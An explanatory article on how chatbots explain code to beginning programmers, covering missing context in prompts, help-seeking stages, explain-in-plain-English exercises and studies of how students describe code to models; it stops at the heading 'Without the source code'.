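# Chatbots as Explainers of Code for Beginning Programmers

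## How a chatbot explains code

A large language model (or simply a model) is a program trained on very large amounts of text and computer code that writes a reply to a text input. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a chat interface to a model. People who are learning to program can use a chatbot to write code for a task they describe, which is code generation, or to explain code they paste in, which is code explanation. Beginners can run generated code to see whether it works, but they can't check an explanation this way. Partly for this reason, findings about how well chatbots generate code, or how code generation affects students, may not apply to code explanation.

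Most research on the subject concerns students in an introductory course, meaning a first or second university programming course (often called CS1 and CS2 in American universities). A help request is a question a beginner asks a chatbot or a human tutor about a programming task, and it may be as short as "explain this" above twenty lines of code.

### What the model receives and returns

The prompt is everything the user types or pastes in for the model to answer. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *A systematic review of research on large language models* (Zhu, Xu and Ericson, 2025), which covers 42 studies of programming education from 2023 to March 2024, describes prompts as natural-language inputs that direct the model towards the output the user wants. The wider sense is more useful for questions about code, because the pasted code matters at least as much as the question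 typed with it.

The context is all the information the model is given when it answers: the prompt, the earlier messages in the conversation, any files that a tool supplies, and usually instructions from the company behind the chatbot. Software splits the context into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model uses the whole sequence to compute how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Many textbooks show code that adds up a list and divides by its length next to the word "average", so a model given such code will very probably produce that word.

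Unless it has a tool that executes code, a chatbot explains a program by predicting text, without running the program. Given `sum([80, 0, 70])`, a Python interpreter performs the addition, while a model produces the text most likely to follow, which for a sum this small will almost always be the correct 150. Many recent models first write out intermediate steps, following each variable line by line. This helps with longer programs, but the written trace is still a prediction of what the code does. If the chatbot can execute code, the tool runs the program and its output goes into the context, so the model can base its reply on an actual result. The tool can run only the code it has, so if a beginner pastes a function that calls another function and leaves the other one out, the run stops with an error.

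Gaps in a chatbot's context are common because beginners usually paste a snippet, or fragment of code, rather than a whole program. Some tools narrow these gaps through retrieval. Before the model answers, they search the project, or repository (the software's complete set of files, including documents and settings), for relevant passages and add them to the context. Assistants inside a code editor often do this, while a chatbot in a browser window generally has only what the user has pasted, uploaded or linked.

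The model behind the interface also matters. For *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected recent chat logs from 16 computer science students, 13 of whom supplied a conversation about programming. The logs came from ChatGPT running GPT-5, two versions of Google's Gemini, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2, Qwen-3 and Doubao. Two students who say they "asked AI" may have used models of quite different ability, and developers have since released stronger successors to several of these.

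### A function that depends on another file

Suppose a beginner working on a small grading program comes across the following function, pastes it into a chatbot, and asks, "What does this do?"

```python
def result(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(clean(scores))
```

`sum(scores)` adds up the scores and `len(...)` counts the items in a list, so the function divides a total by a count. `clean()` is defined in another file, which the beginner has not pasted. A chatbot would probably reply, "This returns the average score."

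Take the scores 80, 0 and 70. The total is 150 whatever `clean()` does, because `sum` works on the original list. If `clean()` drops zeros (perhaps because a zero marks a test that the student missed), the count is 2 and the function returns 75. If `clean()` drops duplicates, the count is 3 and the function returns 50. Other lists separate the possibilities further:

| Scores | `clean()` drops zeros | `clean()` drops duplicates | Ordinary average |
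|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 0, 70 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| 80, 80, 70 | 76.7 | 115 | 76.7 |
| 0, 0 | error: division by zero | 0 | 0 |

The sentence "this returns the average" is true of the version that drops zeros only if "average" means the average of the non-zero scores, which a teacher might well mean. For the version that drops duplicates, the sentence is true when the scores are 80, 0 and 70 but false when they are 80, 80 and 70, because the function then returns a number higher than any of the scores.

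The two lines the beginner pasted do not determine the result, which also depends on `clean()`. A careful reply would point this out and either ask for that function or state an assumption about it. A reply that describes `clean()` as if its code were in the context may be correct by luck. If it is false, it is a hallucination, the usual term for a model's fluent but false statement, such as a reference to a function that does not exist. The beginner cannot tell a correct guess from a false one by reading the reply, since the wording can be identical. Explanations can also be wrong when the context contains everything needed.

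### Four questions about code

Beginners use "explain" for at least four requests, and each one depends on different information.

To answer "What does this code do?", a chatbot needs the snippet and the definitions of whatever the snippet uses. Programming teachers have long asked students the same question in explain-in-plain-English exercises.

To answer "Why does it fail?", a chatbot also needs the error message, the input that caused the failure, and what the beginner expected to happen. If `result()` stops with a division by zero on the scores 0 and 0, the error message will point to the line that divides, but the error occurs because `clean()` has emptied the list. A chatbot that receives only the message and the line can do little more than list possible causes.

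A chatbot needs the least information about a student's own code to answer "What does this concept mean?" A student who asks what `len` does, or what a list is, needs an answer that holds for every Python program, and seeing the student's files would not improve it much.

At the other extreme, the snippet alone contains almost none of the answer to "How does this part fit the project?" To find out which other functions call `result()`, or what would break if somebody changed `clean()`, one has to look through the rest of the project.

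These requests overlap in practice, and researchers categorize them differently. Fowles, Falor and colleagues (2026), in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, gave students separate boxes to tick for explaining code, explaining concepts, debugging (finding and fixing errors) and writing code. Other surveys combine code and concepts in one item or ask only about concepts, so percentages from different surveys may not be directly comparable.

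### How many students ask

Students now use chatbots for explanations at least as often as for producing code. *Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (Lepp, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 210 students in a second programming course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Of these, 183 (87.1%) had used an AI tool during the course, 169 of them ChatGPT. On a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (every week), the average was 2.75 for seeking explanations, 2.74 for finding errors and 2.03 for generating code. An average of 2.75 falls between "a couple of times" and "every other week". The course materials suggested that students could ask an AI to explain the logic of code they did not understand, which may have raised the average for explanations. About a third of the class did not answer the survey.

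Fowles and colleagues found a similar order of preference in a first programming course at Utah State University in autumn 2025, where students mostly used AI to debug and to explain code and concepts. When asked whether their use had changed over the semester, 30 of 89 students wrote that they had come to use AI more for understanding, and only 5 wrote that they used it more to generate code. These students had an unusual reason to want explanations. The course allowed AI without restriction, but each student had to explain the submitted program to a teaching assistant in a weekly 15-minute interview that decided 70% of the assignment mark. Students may also have understated how much code they took from a chatbot. In logs of their editing, 68.1% of the characters entered into their programs were pasted, compared with 61.0% a year earlier, when the course banned AI. This is not proof, because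 a paste can be a student's own code moved from one place to another.

Larger surveys have asked less specific questions. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 British undergraduates across all subjects in December 2025 for *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*. They found that 61% had used an AI assistant to explain concepts while preparing assessed work, up from 36% in the 2024 edition, and 17% had used AI that academic year to write code for any purpose. Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues (2025) surveyed 410 computing students in the Netherlands for *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* and found that about 60% used generative AI at least weekly to learn about topics and concepts. Among those at vocational colleges, 69% used it at least weekly to find and fix bugs.

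Programmers continue to use AI to learn after graduation. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 64% of developers used AI to learn, up from 44% a year earlier. The 64% comes from a February 2026 survey of almost 900 developers, which Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, designed with OpenAI. Chung's *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) reports that ten of the fourteen students in a class (71%), nearly all of them graduate students, used AI to explain code or concepts. All of these percentages are self-reported, and none of the surveys included a count of questions about how a part fits into a project.

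### Five stages of asking for help

In 1981, Sharon Nelson-Le Gall divided the way children seek help from other people into five stages: noticing the need for help, deciding to ask, choosing a helper, asking, and judging the reply. *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (Xiao, Hou et al., 2025) goes through the same stages for beginners who turn to chatbots, and most of the scheme still applies.

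Beginners can find it hard to notice that they need help. *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (Nelson-Le Gall, 1985) points out that learners must already know something to recognise what they do not know, so those with very little knowledge may ask less than those with a moderate amount. For example, a beginner who reads `sum` and `len`, thinks "average" and moves on will not ask what `clean()` does in the same code. A teacher walking past the desk can notice the trouble and step in, but a chatbot normally replies only after the student has written something.

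People deciding whether to ask for help weigh the benefit against drawbacks such as embarrassment or admitting that they cannot manage alone. With a chatbot, no other person is watching, and there is some evidence that this matters. In *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education*, Luik, Naruskov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 236 students in a university database course. Students who found asking for help threatening reported using AI more often and for a wider range of activities. The association was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.22 for frequency, where 0 means no association) and was calculated from only 137 of the 236 students. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot establish that the fear came first. Students who generally prefer hints and explanations to finished answers also reported more frequent use, so shy students looking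 for solutions do not fully account for the frequent use.

A student's choice of human helper depends on who is competent and who is willing. Willingness hardly matters with a chatbot, which is available at any hour, so the student mainly chooses what role to give it. Nelson-Le Gall distinguishes executive help, where the learner wants somebody else to solve the problem, from instrumental help, where the learner wants just enough help to solve it alone. According to Xiao and colleagues, many students use a model as a supplier of solutions when they could use it as a tutor. If the chatbot does the thinking that the exercise should train, the student is offloading, whether or not its answer is right.

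Wording and context belong to the fourth stage, asking. Nelson-Le Gall counts catching a teacher's eye or looking puzzled among a pupil's strategies for getting help. A tutor sitting nearby can also open the other file. A chatbot lacks whatever the student leaves out of the prompt, unless it came up earlier in the conversation or a tool supplies it. The request about `result()`, "What does this do?", does not specify whether the student wants a general description or wants to know what happens to a zero, and it omits the code for `clean()`. Inexperienced learners tend to make less specific requests because they have not worked out exactly what the problem is, and beginners in programming may also lack the technical words for it.

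Reliability belongs to the fifth stage, judging the reply. Nelson-Le Gall was largely concerned with whether the helper responded and whether the help was useful. A chatbot nearly always responds, so the main question becomes whether the response is true. Accepting a wrong answer from a chatbot is over-reliance, whereas offloading can happen even when the answer is correct. Xiao and colleagues trained students in choosing and asking, arguing that the last stage often depends on how well those two have gone. This is reasonable, since a prompt that includes `clean()` gives the model what it needs for a correct answer, but the student still has to check the reply. Here the student can do so by running `result()` on 80, 0 and 70, because the whole project is on their own computer. If it returns 75, the function does not average all the scores. If it returns 50, the student still cannot tell an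 ordinary average from a function that drops duplicates, and has to try 80, 80 and 70 as well.

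## Why beginners find it hard to put code into words

To ask a chatbot about code, a beginner has to describe something about it, even if only what the program should have done. Programming teachers regard describing code as a separate skill. The student has to understand what the code is for, which takes more than knowing what each line does, and judge which details a reader could not work out alone.

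Weaker students tend to describe code line by line. In an introductory course that Kerschbaumer and colleagues studied, high-performing students wrote more comments (notes in a program that the computer ignores) explaining the task, while failing students more often described syntax or implementation details. Giacaman, Terragni and colleagues (2026) summarise that result in *Commenting with Copilot*, a study of their own students' comments.

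### Explain-in-plain-English tasks

In an explain-in-plain-English task, a student reads a short piece of code, usually a single function, and states its purpose in ordinary language. Teachers typically ask for a short, high-level description and rule out a step-by-step account. The following function is from an example in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), with the letters changed. The student may assume `a` is a list of whole numbers and `b` and `c` are whole numbers.

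```python
def f(a, b, c):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        if a[i] == b:
            a[i] = c
```

Good names would give the purpose away, so the exercise uses single letters. Two students might describe the function like this:

- Vague: "It goes through the list and changes some of the numbers."
- Sufficient: "It replaces every `b` in the list `a` with `c`."

The vague description is true, but it also fits a function that doubles every negative number, because it leaves out which numbers change and what they become. Another student might write that the function looks at each position in turn, compares the number there with `b` and, if they are equal, puts `c` in its place. That description is complete, but a student could write it by translating the code line by line, without noticing that the function is a find-and-replace.

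Many teachers avoid setting these tasks because marking the answers takes time and judgement. Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, proposed an automatic check. A model writes a function from the student's description, without seeing the original code, and the function is then run on test inputs to see whether its results match the original's. For the function above, a test might use the list 3, 5, 3 with `b` = 3 and `c` = 0, and expect the list to become 0, 5, 0. The vague description does not specify this behaviour, so a function written from it would almost certainly fail the test.

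Smith and Zilles tried the check on students' answers from past exams in an introductory Python course, and it agreed moderately well with human graders. The main difference was that the check was more lenient towards line-by-line descriptions. This is expected, because such a description contains enough information for the model to rebuild the function. Passing therefore shows that a description is complete, but not that the student has understood the function's purpose, which human graders also look for. To address this, *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) proposes having a model split the student's answer into segments and match each one to the lines of code it describes. A line-by-line answer breaks into many small segments, whereas "replaces every `b` with `c`" covers the whole loop at once.

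In *Explaining Code with a Purpose*, Denny, Smith and colleagues (2024) had students in an introductory course write explanations of code that also served as prompts, so that one exercise trained both reading code and writing prompts.

### Describing a function from examples

Explain-in-plain-English tasks give students finished code to describe. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), students had no code to read and had to describe a function well enough for a model to write it. The 120 students, 40 each from Northeastern University, Oberlin College and Wellesley College in the United States, had all completed one introductory programming course but no later one.

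Each student worked on 8 of 48 problems, most of which the researchers had adapted from the introductory courses at the three institutions. The screen showed the function's name, the names of its inputs and a few examples of inputs with their correct outputs. For a function called `exp`, one example showed that the list 2, 2, 2 with the value 3 should give 8, 8, 8. Nguyen and colleagues gave no written statement of the task because learners in an earlier study by other researchers had copied the experts' wording in up to 49% of submissions on the harder topics. A copied description can't be used to judge whether a beginner could have written it.

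The student typed a description, and Codex (code-davinci-002), a model OpenAI first released in 2021, wrote a function from it. The software ran the function on the examples and showed the student the code and any failures. Students could then edit the description, but not the code, and try again, or they could give up and move on. Codex solved 46% of the problems on a common Python benchmark. GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, solved 67% but was too slow for the experiment.

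On average, students eventually solved 57% of their problems, but only 24% of their submissions led to working code. One student succeeded on the 32nd attempt at a problem, and another gave up after 26. Eventual success ranged from 33% on sorting problems to 74% on problems about text. These students had all passed a course in which they wrote code for similar problems.

The results depended partly on luck, because Codex can write different code each time it receives the same description. To allow for this, Nguyen and colleagues generated many programs from each description with StarCoder, an open model nearly as capable, and estimated how often the description would work. The average success rate was 22%. Students whose only programming experience was the introductory course averaged 17%, against 24% for those with more experience. Students who were the first in their families to go to college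 also averaged 17%, against 23% for the others. Students who grew up speaking no English at home did about as well as the rest, though all of them had been admitted to selective American institutions that require fluency.

Students also struggled to repair a description that had failed. In interviews, 48 of them said they had added detail, which was the most common response. When a student succeeded after two or more attempts, the final description was on average about nine words longer than the first. But in 104 submissions, Codex wrote the same wrong code from the edited description as before, and 70 of the 340 abandoned problems were cases of this kind. At other times it wrote a new function although the student had changed nothing, which left some students unsure whether their edits mattered. Practice within the session did not noticeably help, since students who met a problem at the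 end did no better on it than students who met it at the beginning.

The task combined two difficulties, because students had to find the pattern in the examples before they could describe it. When they talked about which problems were hard, 44 mentioned putting their understanding into English, 35 mentioned spotting the pattern and only 8 mentioned being able to write the code themselves. Students were not always good judges of difficulty, however, since they most often named mathematics as the easiest topic but had a success rate of only 54% there.

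Mistaken beliefs about the model may have made the editing worse. When interviewers asked the 120 students how they thought it worked, 46 described a system that looks for keywords, and 16 of those thought it looked the keywords up in something like a dictionary or database. Another 13 thought it worked through their description one line at a time. A model actually uses the whole prompt to predict each piece of the code. Only 19 students compared it to ChatGPT or Copilot (GitHub's coding assistant), and their descriptions worked slightly more often than the other students' (27% against 22%).

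Beginners who think a description works because of its keywords will naturally try to fix a failed one by finding the right word. One student felt that "computerized words" gave more control over the model, citing a function that returned a value only after the description mentioned returning one. That change added both a technical term and a missing fact, and either could explain the improvement.

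### Vocabulary or information

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between the two explanations. Beginners may lack the technical vocabulary of the expert-written code and documentation that models are trained on, or they may leave out information the model needs. The team, which included three researchers from the earlier study, used 1,749 descriptions that 80 students wrote for that study.

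A clearly worded description can still fail if it leaves out a detail. The function `total_bill` takes a grocery list and a tax rate. A student wrote that it should multiply each quantity by its price, add up the results and multiply the sum by one plus the tax rate. For six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves at 3.50, with 7% tax, that gives 15.4401. The example on the screen showed 15.44, so the code failed. The student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the next version passed.

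To test the effect of vocabulary, Lucchetti and colleagues took 953 descriptions, each student's first and last for each problem. They picked 12 programming concepts, such as list, string (a piece of text), loop and return, and marked the words that students had used for each. Then they replaced those words with another term for the same concept and left the rest of the description unchanged. For instance, "convert the input into integers" became "convert the input into whole numbers". They tried 65 such substitutions, using both standard and nonstandard terms that students actually use.

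The researchers then had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), write programs from each description before and after the change. They generated 200 programs for each description and counted how many passed the tests. Only one term differed between the original and changed descriptions, so any reliable difference in the pass rate must come from that term.

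Vocabulary does not seem to be the main obstacle, since Lucchetti and colleagues found no reliable gain from replacing informal terms with standard ones in failing descriptions. Most substitutions changed the success rate only slightly. Only two reliably raised it, both with the larger model only, and about that many would be expected by chance in 130 comparisons. Calling a list a "set" lowered the success rate considerably, probably because a set in Python is a different kind of data that has no order and drops duplicates. Writing "print" or "display" for "return" also lowered it, since a function that prints a value does not hand it back to the rest of the program. These words misdescribe the task as well as being poor style, so vocabulary and information cannot be separated completely. Even the standard phrase "iterate through", which a professional might well write, reliably lowered the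 larger model's success rate.

To test the role of information, Lucchetti and colleagues looked at what students changed between attempts. They selected the 33 problems on which at least five students had submitted more than once, and reconstructed 303 sequences, each containing one student's attempts at one problem. Experienced teachers of introductory courses listed the facts, or clues, that a description of each problem should contain. The problem `total_bill` had eight, including the rounding. The teachers recorded which clues were in the student's first description, and whether each edit added a clue, removed one, changed the amount of detail in one, or left the content unchanged. The researchers also grouped the descriptions by how the resulting code behaved on the tests, so they could see when a student had returned to an earlier wrong result.

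When the final description contained every clue, students succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% when at least one clue was missing. The 40% success rate is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail". In most of the successes with a clue missing, either the student had written the answers to the examples into the description, so the code would have failed on any other input, or the function's name supplied the clue.

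Students who circled back to an earlier wrong result eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who did not. About 90% of these circles involved a missing clue, yet three quarters of the edits made inside them only reworded the existing clues or adjusted their detail. Of the 44 sequences that escaped a circle, 13 did so through a new clue, 20 through more detail about an old one, and only 7 through a trivial edit.

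The evidence on vocabulary is stronger than the evidence on information, because Lucchetti and colleagues changed the terms and measured the effect but only observed which clues students had included. Students who include every clue may also write better descriptions in other ways. The teachers drew up the lists of clues partly by reading successful descriptions, so some association between clues and success was almost inevitable. A more direct test would add the missing clue to failed descriptions and generate the code again. Still, it is hard to see how better wording could have made the model round the bill, and the experiment rules out the idea that a glossary of technical terms would solve most of the students' problems.

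A description can also fail when it includes every necessary detail but is ambiguous. One student asked for the total mass of the planets in a dictionary (a Python structure that stores values under names, or keys) and wrote "if the key is a planet". The dictionary was itself called `planets`, so the phrase was ambiguous to a reader who could see the variable names. The model wrote code that checked whether each key was in the dictionary, which is always true.

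### What failed first prompts left out

Students using a chatbot can correct a description over several messages. Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined how they do so in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming Tasks*. The study covered more than 900 engineering students who attempted six problems in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland in the second semester of 2024. The students saw a picture of the task with example inputs and outputs, and wrote prompts for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which did not receive the picture.

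The first set had three fairly easy problems, such as counting the negative numbers in a list, and the second set was harder. In the first set, 675 students wrote at least one first prompt that produced incorrect code, compared with 821 in the second. The researchers checked about half of these failed prompts for elements they thought every successful prompt should contain. The percentages below are the shares of failed first prompts that lacked each element.

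| Missing element | Count negatives | Sum even numbers | Find last zero | Sort part of a list | Spread ones in a grid | Add binary numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of value returned | 94% | 87% | 88% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Names of the inputs | 90% | 82% | 82% | 36% | 80% | 57% |
| What the inputs are | 79% | 74% | 70% | 41% | 52% | 29% |
| What the output should be | 64% | 83% | 89% | – | – | – |
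| What the function should do | 44% | 73% | 80% | 93% | 34% | 58% |
| Name of the function | 33% | 17% | 14% | 17% | 10% | 7% |

(The harder functions changed existing data instead of returning a value, so the row about the output does not apply to them.)

The most common omissions were probably not the main causes of failure. Pădurean and colleagues counted missing input names as mistakes, although their software did not strictly require them, and a model can often infer the type of value from the rest of the prompt. The researchers examined only failed prompts, so it is unknown how many successful prompts omitted the same elements. The number of omissions also had little to do with how many messages a student sent to repair the prompt. The correlation was close to zero on three problems and below 0.2 on the others.

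The row about what the function should do is more informative. Prompts that didn't adequately explain the task also tended to contain irrelevant or wrong material, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.93 on the harder problems. Pădurean and colleagues suggest that these students had misunderstood the problem. If so, the students needed to go back to the examples, and advice to add detail would not have helped much.

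Some failed prompts needed only trivial fixes. One student carefully described the sum of the even numbers and received a correct calculation, but the model had named the function `sum_even_numbers` instead of the required `foo`. The student asked it to rename the function and then one of the inputs. Nearly all students whose first prompt failed on an easy problem went on to solve it. On the three harder problems, 75%, 60% and 44% did, but students needed to solve only one of them for their mark, so some may have had little reason to continue.

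The researchers also analysed what 174 students wrote about their repairs in the second set. Most often, students clarified their request or added detail, often after looking at the picture of the problem again. Fewer studied the failed tests or traced the generated code to find the error. Some pasted the failed tests into the next message and let the model fix the code, which can work without the student understanding what was wrong. No strategy was clearly linked to solving more problems. Writing code in the prompt had a weak positive correlation with success (0.20), but only twelve students reported doing it.

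### Repeats with newer models

The models in these experiments are all far weaker than those of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a repeat with a current model. The closest is *Say What?* by Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues (2026), a study of the same Auckland course a year later, in which 919 students worked on the three easier problems in the second semester of 2025. Students could type their prompts or dictate them. Typed first prompts succeeded 52%, 58% and 36% of the time, and at least 98% of the students who began by typing eventually solved each problem. Prompts that students dictated and sent without editing succeeded less often on the first two problems, at 35% and 38%. But the study still used GPT-4o mini, so it did not test how much a better model would help.

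Giacaman and colleagues have data from 2023 to 2026 on a somewhat different exercise. Each year, second-year students at Auckland looked at a picture of a finished Java class (a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it) and had to get Copilot to reproduce its behaviour by writing only comments. This resembles an explain-in-plain-English task with an automatic check. Of 3,483 final results from 1,161 students, 99.3% passed the tests.

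This success rate does not show that describing code has become easy, because the students had more experience than those in the other studies, could try as often as they liked, and were given a starter file that already contained the names and outlines of the functions. About 77% of their comments stated what the code should achieve, 21% stated how, and only 0.4% gave a reason. For code with several steps, however, 94% of the comments described the procedure. Students seem to fall back on retelling the steps when code is too complicated to sum up. These patterns were broadly similar in all four years.

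Better models will probably produce correct code despite some omissions that made Codex fail. A strong model might well round a grocery bill to two decimal places without being told to, since that is a sensible default. But no model could infer that a function has to be called `foo`.

### When the code is already in the prompt

These studies all measure how well a student can describe code that a model then has to write. When a student pastes in a finished function and asks what it does, the code already includes the function's name, inputs, return type and rounding. The student does not have to mention them, so the success rates and the table of missing elements do not apply to requests for explanations.

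The finding about vocabulary may carry over, depending on whether the student's question includes code. If it does, a model can detect from the code that what the student calls a set is really a list. Without code, the model has only the student's term to go on, so a student who asks "How do sets work?" but means lists will get a correct explanation of sets. Lucchetti and colleagues did not test either case.

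Students still have to judge what the reader lacks even when the prompt includes all the code, because a program shows what it does but not what the student wanted it to do. Suppose a student pastes both `result()` and `clean()` and asks why the scores 80, 0 and 70 give 75. A chatbot can explain that `clean()` drops the zero. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether a zero means a missed test or a test with every answer wrong, and the code may not show which.

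Students in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had to describe the intended behaviour of code, much as beginners do when they ask about a failure. The generation studies are therefore most relevant to such requests, and less so to a plain "What does this code do?" These studies suggest that beginners will often omit a fact they take for granted and then reword the question when the answer is unhelpful. Researchers have separately used classroom logs to study how often beginners leave such facts out of real help requests.

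Students in the experiments also learned immediately from tests when a description had failed, feedback that is usually absent from a conversation about code. Even so, many did not work out what was missing. However, a chatbot can ask for a missing fact, unlike the version of Codex in the experiment.

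## What beginners leave out of their questions, and what it costs

A student asking for help with a program can include the source code, the error message, a description of the task, and the expected output along with the question. Several logs of conversations with AI tutors show that students often leave out one or more of these. Researchers have measured how leaving out the source code affects the answer, and have partly done so for the error message, but apparently not for the task description or the expected output.

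### What students send

CodeHelp is a web-based tutor that explains errors and suggests approaches without writing solution code. *Patterns of Student Help-Seeking When Using a Large Language Model-Powered Programming Assistant* (Sheese, Liffiton and colleagues, 2023) analyses the queries that one introductory class sent to it over 12 weeks in spring 2023, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Of the 52 students, 49 used it and sent 2,591 queries. The researchers set aside 509 that nearly repeated the student's previous query and sorted the rest by hand. Half (1,038) were about how to write something for an assignment, 40% (833) were about code that did not work, and 8% (161) were about a concept or a feature of the language. The other 2% contained no request and were usually just code.

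The CodeHelp form has separate boxes for the programming language, the code, the error message and the question. Even so, 58% of the debugging queries indicated what went wrong but not what should have happened. Another 31% gave both, and 11% gave only the intended outcome.

Some of the 58% needed no more information. One student pasted a few lines of code with an `IndentationError`, which Python reports when the lines of a block do not line up, and asked why it appeared. The code and the error message are enough to answer that, but code alone is not enough when a program runs normally and prints the wrong number. The form had no box for the intended result, which may have made students more likely to leave it out. The people sorting the queries agreed only moderately on which ones gave just the intended outcome (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect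 agreement), so the exact split is uncertain.

Many students wrote very little. In 8% of queries the question box contained fewer than ten characters, and in 14% students had copied at least four fifths of the text from an exercise. Of the 49 students, 41 sent at least one query of these two kinds, and 12 did so in more than half of their queries. A copied exercise describes the task but doesn't show how far the student has got. One student put "how do I" in front of the instructions for a function that removes the middle of a piece of text, and included no code. CodeHelp outlined the whole solution in words, although the student may have been stuck on only one step.

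Sheese and colleagues point out that CodeHelp often gave a useful reply to a nearly empty question. The reply typically described what the code seemed to be for and listed possible errors. Students who get useful answers to such questions have little reason to write more next time.

Students left out even more when they typed into an ordinary chat window. In *A Preliminary Analysis of Students' Help Requests with an LLM-powered Chatbot*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2024) studied a GPT-4 tutor in a large first programming course in Canada in autumn 2023. They took the first request from each of 73 students working on an assignment about `if` statements and loops. Two experts decided which information was essential for each type of request, and GPT-4 then checked whether each request contained a specific question, the problem statement, the student's code, its output and a test case. Only 18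 requests (24.7%) contained everything the experts considered essential.

The largest group, 30 students, wanted to know what to do next. Nineteen of them sent only a question, such as how to do "the function reverse sentence", without their code or a description of the problem. Another 17 students sent only their code or a greeting. Seven requests were about debugging, too few for a meaningful percentage.

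The experts' standard was their judgement of what a tutor needs, and Xiao and colleagues did not test whether complete requests received better answers. Their sample was also small and self-selected, from a course of 1,068 students. Still, the completeness of a request was almost unrelated to the student's confidence, fluency in English or score on a question about the topic, with every correlation at 0.07 or below, so the weakest students do not seem to be the only ones who leave things out.

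Students in a second course still often reported trouble without asking anything. In *Analysis of Types of Inquiries in Student-AI Interaction*, Amoozadeh and Alipour (2026) classified 830 prompts that 72 students at an American university sent to a GPT-4 assistant during two lab sessions in autumn 2025. They sorted the prompts into 18 types that other researchers had developed for questions to human tutors. In 168 prompts (20%), the student made a statement like "I don't understand inheritance", which doesn't show whether the student wants a definition, an example or help with a particular line.

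In Amoozadeh and Alipour's counts, requests for a yes or no, such as whether a piece of code was correct, slightly outnumbered these statements in the first session (88 to 86), and questions about how to do something outnumbered them in the second (104 to 82). The paper nevertheless calls the statements the most frequent type in both sessions. They were common as opening prompts, making up about half of those in the first session. The classification does not cover whether students pasted any code, so it is evidence about unclear questions but not about missing context.

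In another recent study, students rarely stated the requirements for what they wanted. *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) examined 962 prompts that 105 first-year students at the University of Sydney recorded in weekly journals. The students were building an app with a tool that requires little programming, so their prompts were mostly about designing and making things rather than explaining code. In 17.9% of the prompts, students asked for a component, such as a formula or a screen, without giving the requirements of the wider system. They specified the requirements for what they asked for in only 5.3% of the prompts, although the course had taught them to do this.

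The 5.3% depends on how the authors classified ambiguous prompts. Of the 261 prompts they both coded, the first author coded 29 as exploring alternative designs, while the second author coded the same 29 as stating constraints. By the second author's coding, the share could be about three times as high. They also coded each message separately, so a constraint given two messages earlier did not count, even though the model could still use it.

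### Why students leave things out

In late 2023, Rahe and Maalej gave 37 beginners in Hamburg a Java exercise and optional access to a chatbot running GPT-3.5 (*How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, 2025). Some of the 23 who used it began by asking about the exercise without including it, and Rahe and Maalej suppose that these students believed the chatbot already knew what they were working on.

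Similar evidence comes from a wider population. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) draws on a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers used models to screen 11,429 conversations about Python, checked the candidates by hand, and found 450 in which the user seemed to expect something the chatbot could not do. In 221 of them, the user expected it to read a web page or another online resource. These users thought they had supplied the documentation or the data, but the model had received only the address. Because the users were anonymous, we don't know how many were beginners. Many current chatbots can also open links.

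People may also write more for a human reader. In a lab study of 20 students in introductory programming courses, Sarma, Steinmacher and Gerosa (2025) found that students working with human tutors gave more context than students using ChatGPT, who wrote short prompts and rarely refined them. The sample was small, and the sessions were about learning concepts. Still, a tutor can draw more out of a student in conversation, while a long, confident reply to a short prompt gives no sign that anything is missing. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) reports that novices' vague prompts often led to unhelpful replies.

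### How a missing fact changes the answer

Suppose a student has written this function to count how many scores are passes:

```python
def count_passes(scores):
    passes = 0
    for s in scores:
        if s > 50:
            passes = passes + 1
        return passes
```

A student pastes a function that checks scores against a pass mark of 50 into a chatbot and asks, "What is wrong with this?" The last line is indented too far, so the function stops after looking at the first score. This is a common mistake, and a chatbot would probably explain it. But the student may have a different problem. If a user typed in the scores, Python will have stored them as text, and the program will crash when it compares the text "80" with the number 50. Or the student may have lost marks because the function doesn't count a score of exactly 50 as a pass.

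The prompt is consistent with all three problems. When the context doesn't show which one the student has, the reply tends to address the most common one. It may describe the code correctly and still not answer the student's question. Unless the chatbot mentions the other possibilities, the student can't tell from the reply that there were any.

Leaving out a fact does no harm when the answer does not depend on it. Rahe and Maalej found that 88.1% of the chatbot's general statements about Java concepts, such as when a certain kind of error occurs, were correct. Only 8.8% of its 80 attempts at the harder part of the exercise were correct, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers had chosen an exercise that GPT-3.5 was bad at.

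### Without the source code

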